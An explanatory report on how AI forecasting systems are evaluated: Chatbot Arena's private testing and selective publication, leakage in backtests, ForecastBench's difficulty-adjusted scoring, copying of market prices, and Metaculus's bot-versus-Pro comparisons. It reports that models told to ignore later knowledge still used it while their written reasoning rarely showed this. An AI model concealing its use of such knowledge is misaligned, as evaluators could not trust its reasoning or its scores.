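Companies can also gain from luck without distorting any single entry, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators estimate each model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. Chatbot Arena doesn't test forecasting, but selective publication works the same way on a forecasting leaderboard.

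*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. In a sample collected from January to March 2025, it found 27 private model versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. The operators published scores only for models that a provider released, so a provider could test many versions and leave the weaker scores unpublished.

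To measure the advantage, Singh's team entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The team also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 20 points. If those are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high. Singh's team also simulated choosing among versions of differing quality, but reported the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in the paper's summary and about 50 points from 20 in the main text.

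### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores and no real data from the leaderboard. The operators put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and say it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. On the Elo scale, a model with an 11-point lead over another should win about 51.6% of their contests. The operators also say their testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every provider. They add that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error.

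The operators are right about the simulation, whose result depends on an assumed spread. They are also right that chance can explain the 17-point gap between the identical copies. But the role of chance supports the complaint, because a provider that can choose the higher of two scores that differ by chance benefits from luck. The software developer Simon Willison objected that the operators had not addressed cherry-picking in their first public reply.

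New votes correct only for luck. If a provider finds a version that voters really do prefer, its advantage lasts. The operators consider this a benefit, since a benchmark should help people find the best model, but it is one only if pleasing these voters is what users need. Willison (2025) quotes an April 2025 statement in which the operators said that Meta's ranked Llama 4 entry was customised to suit human preferences and that Meta should have made this clearer.

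Private testing also gives providers more user requests to train on. When Singh's team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena's operators reply that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters.

Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Singh's team discloses in its paper that many of its members worked at Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard. The operators were defending their own product.

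The operators of the platform, now called Arena, have since changed some of the rules. Under the policy updated in April 2026, a model that providers tested privately gets a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive after its release. Providers may still test and withdraw several private versions, and the policy sets no fixed limit on how many.

### Limits, full publication and statistical corrections

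Singh's team recommends a public limit on private entries, such as three versions at a time. Under the same assumptions as before, the best of three identical copies would score about 8 points too high on average, compared with 20 for the best of 27. Under this limit, a company could still test three new versions every month, so a limit per released model would be stricter.

Singh's team also wants the operators to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions. Readers could then see whether a second-place model was a company's first attempt or the best of 27 versions. The team accepts that companies may have good reasons to keep unreleased models anonymous. An operator could publish each score under a code name and reveal the owner when the company releases a related model.

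Publishing every entry also shows outsiders how many versions a company tested, which they must know to correct for repeated attempts. Suppose a company compares 27 versions of its forecaster with a rival on 100 questions, and each version's probabilities typically differ from the rival's by 10 points. MacKay's margin of 0.02 is enough for a single comparison at the usual 5% error rate. The simplest correction divides that 5% by 27, which raises the required margin to about 0.031.

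A contest can have many more entrants without needing many more questions. If everyone reports honestly, a bound from Frongillo's 2021 paper guarantees a 95% chance of choosing an entrant within 0.1 of the best after about 1,060 questions with 10 entrants, or about 1,520 with 100.

Organisers can also retest the winner on new questions, which removes the effect of luck even if they don't know how many versions the company tried. They must score the new test separately, because averaging it with the old results would only reduce that effect.

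### Who pays for a standard

Much of the burden of running a fair contest falls on the organisers, who can gain from an unfair one. Witkowski's team points out that a single large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is cheaper to administer. Netflix got wide publicity by offering $1 million for the best prediction of its users' film ratings. Leaderboard operators also need companies to keep submitting models. Singh's team suspects that some of Arena's problems grew out of a series of concessions to large providers.

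Funders have more reason to pay for a good standard if they use the forecasts themselves. The US health agency that publishes weekly influenza forecasts, for example, suffers if it relies on a model that was only lucky. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, offered $200,000 in prizes for a forecasting contest in 2018. Aldous accepts that such prizes attract volunteers but questions whether they identify the best forecasters. A funder could spend part of the prize money on retesting the top contestants.

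For journals, the main burden of enforcing standards is the time it takes editors and reviewers. A journal that checks papers against their registrations, as Goldacre's team did for clinical trials, may also lose a striking paper to a journal that doesn't. Rules that take little time to check, such as Hyndman's insistence on beating a simple benchmark, are easier to enforce.

Firms that sell forecasts can gain the most from ignoring a standard, because first place attracts customers whether it came from skill or luck. They can also choose which results to advertise, as Envision did with its AI Weather Quest ranking. AI forecasts are also hard for buyers to judge because, as Paleka's team notes, a model could match human forecasters on ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters, by copying the humans' published predictions. A buyer can ask how many versions the firm tested, run a trial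 on new questions, and make part of the payment proportional to a proper score.

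## Testing language models on questions already answered

Developers of AI forecasters rely heavily on backtests because a live test can take weeks or years to show whether a change to the system helped. But a fair backtest is harder to run with a language model than with older statistical methods. A smoothing method uses only the numbers a researcher gives it, so the researcher can cut off the series at the forecast date. A language model is trained on a vast amount of text, some of which may report the outcome. It may also search the web as it works, and it can draw conclusions from the question itself. Paleka and colleagues have catalogued the ways such tests go wrong.

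### Questions that give away their answers

Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A model tested in 2025 can safely answer no if it can use the test date, because the test includes only questions that have already been answered, and nobody could have confirmed a "yes" by then.

Paleka's team found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset compiled by Danny Halawi and colleagues, including one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another dataset, PROPHET, the share was at least 10%. Evaluators can avoid the flaw by keeping only questions for which they could by now have verified every possible answer, which usually means waiting for the deadline to pass.

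Newer tests still break this rule. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) introduced FABench, a set of 287 yes-or-no questions posed as of 1 July 2026. Some have deadlines as late as the end of 2026, but the set includes only questions that had resolved by 17 September. Its sample question, from the prediction market Polymarket, is whether OpenAI's GPT-6 would be released by 30 September, and a question of this kind can resolve before its deadline only as a yes.

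Questions written from later news reveal their answers in a different way, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in Daily Oracle, a dataset built from news articles, is whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, so a forecaster who knows that the questions come from later news can guess "yes".

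To measure such shortcuts, Paleka's team trained a small 2021 language model on earlier Daily Oracle questions and gave it no news. The paper's main text reports over 80% accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Its appendix instead reports up to 80% on four-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%. On questions from two forecasting platforms, the same method scored only 55% and 59%.

Some developers add a near-copy of each question with the opposite answer, but the questions are still oddly specific. It is better to write only questions that people could plausibly have asked at the time. Wang and colleagues looked for pending events in calendars, news and markets from before the forecast date, and set numerical thresholds by a fixed rule. They disclose that they could see the outcomes when they wrote some of the questions.

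A question's wording can also contain the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, told a language model to write questions from news articles without revealing the answers. Over 40% of the questions they selected still contained the answer. A second model rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a simple text search removed the rest.

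### Search results from the future

Search engines let users exclude pages published after a given date, but the filter often fails. When Paleka's team searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation, and limited the results to January to September 2024, a page dated 14 January mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which was not announced until October.

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often date-limited searches return information from after the date limit. They collected about 100 date-limited Google results for each of 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the limit, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. The figures for the search engine DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

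They found four causes:

- Site owners update old pages. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- Old articles carry new links. Beside a 2016 article, a list of related stories mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- Dates are wrong. A page supposedly last updated in 2020 described Finland joining NATO in 2023.
- Silence can be informative. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and listed no war answered the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

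The team then gave the pages to a language model and asked it to forecast 93 of the questions. Its Brier score was 0.244 without pages, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with pages that strongly hinted at the answer or revealed it. Google had returned the answer for all 93 questions, so the effect on a whole test would be smaller. The same model judged which pages leaked, and it may have misread some pages in the same way both times.

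Filtering out pages that contain later information doesn't fully solve the problem, because later events also affect how today's search engines rank old pages. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returns the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with Covid-19. Paleka's team recommends searching a stored collection with a method based on word counts, or with a search model trained before the events.

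### Training cut-offs

Developers usually state a knowledge cut-off date for their models, but they intend it as guidance for users, so it may not be exact. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a stated cut-off of October 2023 and normally answered that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka's team told it that its cut-off was November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. This may not be leakage, because in October newspapers had already discussed a possible November meeting, and the exact day could have been a guess.

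Paleka's team suggests leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated training cut-off, or using only events after the model's release. The release date is the safer limit, because a fixed model cannot have trained on anything later. But both rules leave fewer questions for the newest models.

Some researchers have tried to test models on questions already answered by instructing them to ignore what they learned in training about the outcomes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on nine models in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. The models forecast much better on questions resolved before their training cut-offs than on later ones, and an instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed just 48% of that gap.

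The later questions might have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, before DeepSeek-V3.2's training cut-off but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204. On questions from after both cut-offs, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse (0.23 to 0.21), so its lead on the 2024 questions probably came from outcomes in its training data.

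Reading a model's reasoning won't reliably reveal whether it used knowledge of later events. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the written explanations contained no reference to later events, yet these models had a larger gap than the others.

FABench leaves a small buffer between its models' cut-offs and the date of its forecasts, 1 July 2026. The stated cut-offs of its three proprietary models are in April or June, and Wang and colleagues had to estimate most of the others. Seven of the eight models they tested with search came out after 1 July, so only one qualifies under the release-date rule.

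They argue that the models did not know the outcomes because they scored poorly without search. FABench converts the Brier score to an index:

$$\text{Brier Index} = 100\left(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier}}\right)$$

Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50. Without search, the eight models scored between 50.3 and 55.0. These scores rule out large-scale memorisation, but the models could still have remembered a few answers. The answer was yes for 62% of the questions, so a forecaster who said 62% every time would score 51.5. If that forecaster also knew 5% of the answers, the score would rise to only 52.7.

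Plotting accuracy without search against the date of each question is a more revealing check, which *WorldReasoner* (2026) applies to 345 questions. A drop in accuracy after the training cut-off suggests that the model knew some of the earlier answers.

### Copied human forecasts

From May 2023, users of the prediction market Manifold bet on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that had read the market's page could copy its probability and score the same as the crowd.

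Paleka's team suggests giving the model the market's forecast openly and measuring how much the model improves on it. Wang and colleagues instead blocked 14 prediction-market sites, although news articles may still quote betting odds. With search, six of their models scored from 1.8 index points below the market price to 2.7 above it. This comparison covers only 54 questions, too few to settle whether the models or the market did better.

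### Frozen document collections

Many newer systems search a fixed set of documents with reliable dates instead of the live web. Chandak's team used Common Crawl News, an archive of news pages saved as they appeared. For each question, the model could see articles only up to one month before the resolution date. The 302 test questions were from May to August 2025, after the April release of the model the team had trained. Even with the one-month gap, searching the archive improved accuracy by 9–18% across models.

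*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed January to March 2026 one day at a time. AI agents searched up to 7.36 million stored articles and could revise their forecasts on 330 questions. The team blocked all other internet access after an earlier trial with the search engine Brave. On a simulated 30 January, Brave had returned a page dated 9 January that listed the medallists of an Olympic ski race held on 8 February.

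Bad questions remain a problem even with a frozen collection. One draft question asked which country a health agency would review alongside the United States at a meeting in April 2026. Public evidence had pointed to Mexico since November 2025, even though the question looked like a real forecast. Goel and colleagues had models with web access find the earliest date on which each answer could be inferred, and dropped questions like this one.

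Their search model finished training in mid-2025, so it could not have learned which articles would matter in 2026. Chandak's team used the same search model for questions from May to August 2025, for which this protection is weaker.

A frozen collection also leaves out much of what a real forecaster could read. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) criticizes this approach for cutting agents off from the live web. The paper's system instead filters live pages, but Wang and colleagues point out that the filter sees the correct answer. In one case, the filter withheld a legitimate forecast of award nominations because it matched the outcome, even though it was published two days before the announcement.

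FABench combines an archive of 20.1 million news pages with live search. A language model that sees neither the question nor the answer checks the live pages for later information. It withheld 16% of them. A more thorough second check of 3,087 pages found later information in only 14 that had passed the first.

The archive alone gave the models about four-fifths of the improvement they got from the archive and live search together. Adding live search helped most on technology, health and culture, where company and regulator pages often matter. Live search alone beat the archive alone by at most 1.5 index points for any model. Leaks or the extra sources could explain some of that lead.

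### Consistency checks

Evaluators can also test a forecaster without knowing any outcomes, by asking related questions and checking whether the answers fit together. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 55% chance of not happening. The two should add up to 100%. Lowering each by 7.5 points, to 52.5% and 47.5%, improves the combined Brier score whatever happens:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
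|---|---|---|
| 60% and 55% | 0.463 | 0.563 |
| 52.5% and 47.5% | 0.451 | 0.551 |

Other checks compare the probability a model gives to two events both happening with the probability it gives to each, or compare its answers to the same question in different words. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that results on some of these checks correlated strongly with Brier scores. Evaluators can use these checks on questions about 2028, whose answers are not in any model's training data.

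Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, though. A model that gives a 90% chance to an event whose true chance is 10%, and a 10% chance to its opposite, passes the check but is badly wrong. A developer could also adjust a model's answers to fit together without making them more accurate. The evidence that consistency correlates with accuracy itself comes from a backtest, partly on questions generated from news.

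Chandak's team used ten such checks on its trained model. Violations fell by 44% on one measure and 19% on another according to the paper's main text, but by 15% and 4% according to its table of results. The model became less consistent on the simple test of an event and its opposite.

### What a published backtest should report

Readers need at least the following to judge a backtest:

| What to report | What readers can check |
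|---|---|
| Forecast date, question deadlines, and each model's cut-off and release date | Whether the model could have learned the outcomes |
| Who wrote the questions, from what sources, and how many they discarded | Whether the selection or wording gives away answers |
| Which documents the model could search, and the results of a leak audit | Whether search returned later information |
| The score without search | Whether the model had memorised many answers |
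| The share of "yes" answers, a constant baseline, and any human forecasts from the same date | Whether the score shows skill |
| Number of questions, missing answers and margins of error | Whether luck could explain the result |
| How many versions the developer tried, and on which questions | Whether the developer tuned the system to the test |

Scores mean little unless readers know what share of the questions resolved "yes". In an earlier set of 300 Polymarket questions that Wang's team built, only 22% did, and forecasting 22% for every question would have scored 58.4 on the index, the same as the best model's score on the July questions.

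FABench reports most of the items in the table. It also says that two models declined some political questions, and it repeats its comparison of search settings on the 233 questions that every model answered. It gives margins of error for those comparisons, but not for its comparison with the market.

Chandak's team gives the clearest account of its tuning. It made its design choices on 207 questions separate from the test set, which it looked at only at the end. Goel's team also developed its software on older questions, and it ran each model three times. The main text of its paper states that the questions fall after the models' cut-offs but doesn't give the dates. It also compares several kinds of search but doesn't include a score without search.

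*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) backtests a system on 400 question-date pairs and states that its results do not establish how well the system would forecast live. Other papers that report backtests should state this limitation too.

### Why backtests are still useful

Paleka's team concedes it has not proved that these flaws inflated any published result. Some flaws may not change the rankings, if every model benefits equally. Backtests are therefore better for comparing versions of a system than for showing that it matches human experts.

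Questions already answered make comparisons between versions of a forecasting agent fast and repeatable. Goel's team found that GPT-5.5 answered 24.8% of questions correctly when new articles were added each day, but 17.9% when the collection stayed fixed at the starting date. When the team asked each question afresh on the day before it resolved, accuracy rose to 31.2%, which suggests that the agent had been slow to revise its earlier forecasts. A live test could run these versions side by side, but a version built a month later would have to be tested on different questions.

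Backtests can also supply more questions quickly. Besides the 287 July questions, Wang's team built 532 for March 2026. A developer who has to wait for events to happen may have only a few dozen resolved questions when deciding which version to keep.

Backtests cannot yet provide evidence about new models' long-range forecasts. The questions must resolve after the model's cut-off and before the test, and that window is shrinking as developers release models sooner after training. Half of FABench's July questions had deadlines within about two months of the forecast date. A good score on them is weak evidence of how well the same model would forecast events several years away.

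## Live tests of AI forecasters against people: ForecastBench and Metaculus

The outcomes in a live test do not exist yet, so nobody can look them up or train a model on them. This avoids the leakage that spoils many backtests. Organisers comparing AI systems with people must still decide which people to test, when to test them and what information to give each side. ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval make these choices differently.

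### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute has run ForecastBench since 2024. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design. Every two weeks, the organisers draw yes-or-no questions from a bank that their software updates each night. "Market questions" come from four forecasting platforms and prediction markets: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One example is whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The software generates "dataset questions" from templates, using conflict records, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia tables. One example is whether the Philippines would have more riots than its recent average.

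A ForecastBench round originally had 1,000 questions, half of them about combinations of two events. It now has 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions. Entrants give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, each for a different date from a week to ten years ahead. Short-range questions resolve first, so the scores so far depend mostly on them.

ForecastBench's organisers fix each question set ten days before forecasts are due, which gives them time to survey people. AI teams receive the questions at midnight UTC on the due date and have 24 hours to answer, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. The short window makes answering by hand impractical.

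For market questions, entrants on the main "tournament" leaderboard receive the market's probability from the day the organisers fixed the question set. They may use any tools, so they can also look up a newer probability. A separate "baseline" leaderboard tests models without tools or the market's probability.

ForecastBench's rules for missing forecasts have changed. Originally, a blank dataset question counted as a forecast of 50%, and a blank market question counted as the market's probability on the due date. Karger and colleagues accepted that this might look too generous, but they did not want to favour teams that copied prices from the market websites. Under the original rules, a blank market question would on average have scored better than the ten-day-old price in the question file. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an outside analysis of the leaderboard, reports that entrants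 now need to answer 95% of the questions and that blanks count as 50%. This penalises blanks on market questions, because a 50% forecast has a Brier score of 0.25, while the market's average is about 0.08.

### Adjusting for difficulty

The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and AI systems have answered new sets every two weeks since. Some sets are easier than others, so the raw Brier scores of the two groups are not comparable. When the Institute relaunched ForecastBench in autumn 2025, it began subtracting an estimate of each question's difficulty from each score, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*.

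For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market's probability on the due date. Suppose the market's probability is 90% and a forecaster's is 80%. If the event does not happen, the market's squared error is 0.81 and the forecaster's is 0.64, so the adjusted score is 0.64 − 0.81 = −0.17 (lower is better). If the event happens, the errors are 0.01 and 0.04, and the adjusted score is +0.03. A forecaster who always matched the market's due-date probability would score zero.

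Dataset questions have no market price, so the organisers estimate difficulty from the entrants' own results. They fit a model in which the Brier score $b_{ij}$ of forecaster $i$ on question $j$ has one part for the forecaster and one for the question:

$$b_{ij} = \alpha_i + \gamma_j + \text{error}$$

If every entrant does badly on a question, the model estimates a high $\gamma_j$ for it, meaning the question is hard. This works only if enough forecasters have answered overlapping sets of questions. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so they were compared through other models that had answered both old and new questions.

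The Institute tested the method in simulations where it knew each forecaster's true skill. According to Dominus, rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by the ordinary Brier score.

A new entry waits 50 days before it joins the tournament leaderboard, because the organisers found that a reliable estimate of its accuracy takes about that long. A preliminary leaderboard shows results on dataset questions after about ten days. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on this preliminary board, and some commentators announced that AI had caught up. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, only one of the four was still ahead by mid-April.

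The overall score weights the two kinds of question equally, so for the superforecasters, 57 resolved market questions count as much as 521 resolved dataset questions.

### The Brier Index

In March 2026 the Institute changed the scale on which it publishes results. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds argue that few people can interpret a Brier score of 0.086, since its units are squared probabilities. They take the square root and reverse the scale to get the index $100(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier}})$, which FABench also uses. At the time, the best AI systems had an adjusted Brier score of 0.103, which gives an index of 67.9. The superforecasters' 0.086 gives 70.7 (the Institute published 70.6, because 0.086 is rounded).

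The index differs from the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. A forecaster who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't is on the right side every time but scores only 51.

The Institute at first called the index strictly proper, but withdrew the claim on 5 March after two readers objected. On a single question, the square root undoes the squaring and leaves $100(1 - |p - y|)$, a score based on absolute error, which rewards forecasters for exaggerating. The problem shrinks as the number of questions grows. In Kučinskas and colleagues' example of ten independent events, each with a 70% chance, the best forecast to report is already very close to 70%. The index also ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, because the Institute averages the Brier scores first and then converts the average.

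The new scale changed the Institute's estimate of when the best AI scores would match the superforecasters'. The Institute had been making this estimate by extending a straight line through the best AI scores. The line reached the superforecasters' level in March 2027 on the Brier score and in May 2027 on the index, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other.

### The claim of parity in July 2026

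In early July 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that AI had caught up with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute responded on 16 July with *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Its announcement came well before either projected date, but within the margins of error of both.

The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, filters the results and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then reads their reasoning and gives the final probability.

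The Institute tested whether it could rule out that each leading entry was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters.

| Entry | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI, two entries | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

A p-value of 0.41 means that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. None of these results is close to the usual 0.05 threshold. But they don't show that the two are equally accurate, since a test with few questions could miss a real gap.

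Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first named entry to do so. The Institute considered this important because market questions more often need judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions suit language models, which can quickly look up long records and calculate base rates.

The Forecasting Research Institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the statistical link to those predictions grows less reliable with time. It also noted that the scores could shift as more questions resolve, and that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, so the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

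### Good Judgment's objections

A week later, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, charities and businesses, published a reply titled *Not So Fast*. The company has an interest in the outcome because it would lose business if customers decided that a cheap AI system was as good. It also knows more than most about how superforecasters work.

Its first objection is that the Institute compared AI systems that keep improving with a single survey of human forecasters from July 2024. The difficulty adjustment partly answers this, because it measures people in 2024 and AI systems in 2026 against the market of their own time. However, the comparison is fair only if the market stayed equally accurate. If prices became more accurate over those two years, perhaps because traders had begun to use AI, the 2026 market was harder to beat and the adjustment understates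 AI progress, whereas if prices became less accurate, it overstates that progress.

The superforecasters also worked largely alone, with little chance to update their forecasts. Good Judgment cites randomised research in which teams consistently did better than individuals. In its April article, it says that an average of about eight superforecasters answered each question, compared with at least 16 in its own smallest commissions, and that they faced many questions under severe time pressure. The Institute used the median of their forecasts, which provides some of the benefit of averaging without any discussion between forecasters. Cassi's system could search, combine models and review their reasoning. The July result therefore applies to a quick survey of superforecasters, and a well-organised team might have done better.

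Good Judgment would not have chosen these questions either. It takes topics from people who have decisions to make, and complains that some market questions are "dataset questions in market clothing". Its examples are whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The complaint is only partly convincing, because a sports database can settle the Messi question only afterwards. Still, a good score on such questions is weak evidence of how an AI would handle a client's question about an unfamiliar crisis. Good Judgment reports that language models have not matched its superforecasters in client work, but admits that the sample is small.

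Its last objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. Bastani and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system matched the market. The system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters kept their probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's stayed in the low 90s. This is a small test because the Federal Reserve has only eight scheduled meetings a year, and a 100% forecast always scores well when the event happens.

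### What repeating the price would score

In August 2026, Dominus studied the copying of market prices, using 423,396 resolved market forecasts. The Institute shows entrants the market price, so a market score means little unless readers know what an entrant would score by submitting that price unchanged.

The published index starts from a forecaster's adjusted score. The organisers add back the average difficulty of all market questions, which was 0.0769 in August, and convert the sum to the Brier Index. An entrant who matched the due-date price would have an adjusted score of zero and an index of

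$$\left(1 - \sqrt{0.0769}\right) \times 100 \approx 72.3$$

But the price in the question file is ten days older than the due-date price and slightly less accurate. On 3,175 questions for which Dominus had both prices, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the due-date price 0.0767, so repeating the older price worsens the score by 0.0076.

| Forecast | Adjusted score | After adding 0.0769 | Brier Index |
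|---|---|---|---|
| Price shown to entrants | +0.0076 | 0.0845 | 70.93 |
| Price on the due date | 0 | 0.0769 | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | 0.0596 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's top entry | −0.0220 | 0.0549 | 76.6 |

On this scale, the superforecasters scored 4.7 points higher than the market price they saw, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 points higher. Most entrants would have done better by copying the market price, which scores 70.93. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 had a market score at or below that.

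Dominus also ran a significance test on 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions, and found that 442 scored significantly below the market price. The test uses the adjusted score, which sets zero at the market price on the forecast due date. That price is more accurate than the older one forecasters were shown, so some of the 442 may have matched or beaten the older price, although the article describes them as losing to it. The due-date price is arguably still the fairer standard for entrants with web access, who could have looked it up.

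No forecaster significantly beat the market once Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. Without the correction, only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) did so at the 5% level. Dominus argues that these two results don't need the correction because other people had singled out both forecasters weeks earlier. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, the only expert group in the comparison. It is less reasonable for Cassi's system, which the Institute had singled out because it led the leaderboard. Many of the results that put it there were probably in the August data too. A test using only questions that resolved after the July announcement would avoid this overlap.

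The Institute runs its own models twice on identical questions, once with the market price and once without. Their median score was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged as the forecast would have scored 70.93.

None of this proves that a particular entrant copied market prices. One anonymous entry in the top 30 had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of a market price. But about half of all market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecaster will be close to the market. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right".

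Some AI developers have made money by betting against prediction markets, but their gains do not necessarily conflict with these results. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that FutureSearch, a start-up, gained 6% on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September 2026. A developer at another start-up, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Traders can choose to bet only where they think the price is wrong, whereas ForecastBench scores every question. The second case is also famous because it was extreme, ranking as the sixth-best return in that market's history.

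### How the superforecasters' score fell

In April 2026, Good Judgment correctly reported that superforecasters led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. In August the superforecasters' published score was 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts.

On the 57 resolved market questions from their round, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003. The difference of −0.0173 is the superforecasters' adjusted score, which hardly changes because their forecasts and nearly all of the outcomes are settled. The organisers then add back the average difficulty of all market questions in the benchmark, which rose because the newer questions proved harder for the market to predict.

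| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty of all market questions | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Sum | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Published index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

Only scores from the same day are comparable. Cassi's 76.6 from August would have been 81.5 with April's average difficulty, so comparing it directly with the superforecasters' 80.3 from April would wrongly suggest that people were still well ahead. Dominus recommends quoting the adjusted score, which does not drift, and drawing the score for copying the price as a line on the leaderboard.

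The rules also partly determined when AI took the lead. An AI first passed the superforecasters' market score on 29 June, exactly 50 days after the 10 May date on Cassi's entry, so the lead seems to have appeared as soon as the waiting period allowed.

Dominus checked whether the difficulty adjustment favours one side. Forecasters tend to do better relative to the market when the market is unsure, so a set with many such questions could make whoever answered it look better than they are. The superforecasters' set had more of these questions than average but also fewer near-certain ones, and the two effects nearly cancelled. Correcting for the mix of questions moved their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

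### Metaculus FutureEval

Metaculus, the forecasting platform, pays for new human forecasts so that its human baseline doesn't become outdated. In its FutureEval series, developers enter bots in a seasonal tournament with $50,000 in prizes, and ten "Pro Forecasters" answer a random sample of the same questions. Metaculus chooses the Pros for their record on its platform and their clear explanations of their reasoning.

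In spring 2026 the bots faced 297 scored questions, and the Pros answered 99 of them. The Pros had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, so they worked much more like the teams that Good Judgment recommends. The bots forecast in the final 90 minutes. They could search the web for betting odds, but they could not see the Pros' forecasts because the Pros' tournament was private.

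Metaculus forms a bot team from the ten best bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer, then compares the two teams on the questions they share. A bot that was lucky in the qualifying questions therefore brings none of that luck into the comparison. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members'. The head-to-head score for one question is

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bots' probability for the actual outcome}}{\text{Pros' probability for it}}\right)$$

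Suppose the bots give an event 72% and the Pros give it 80%. If the event happens, the bots score $100 \ln(0.72/0.80) \approx -10.5$, where zero is a tie. If it does not, they score $100 \ln(0.28/0.20) \approx +33.6$.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
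| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

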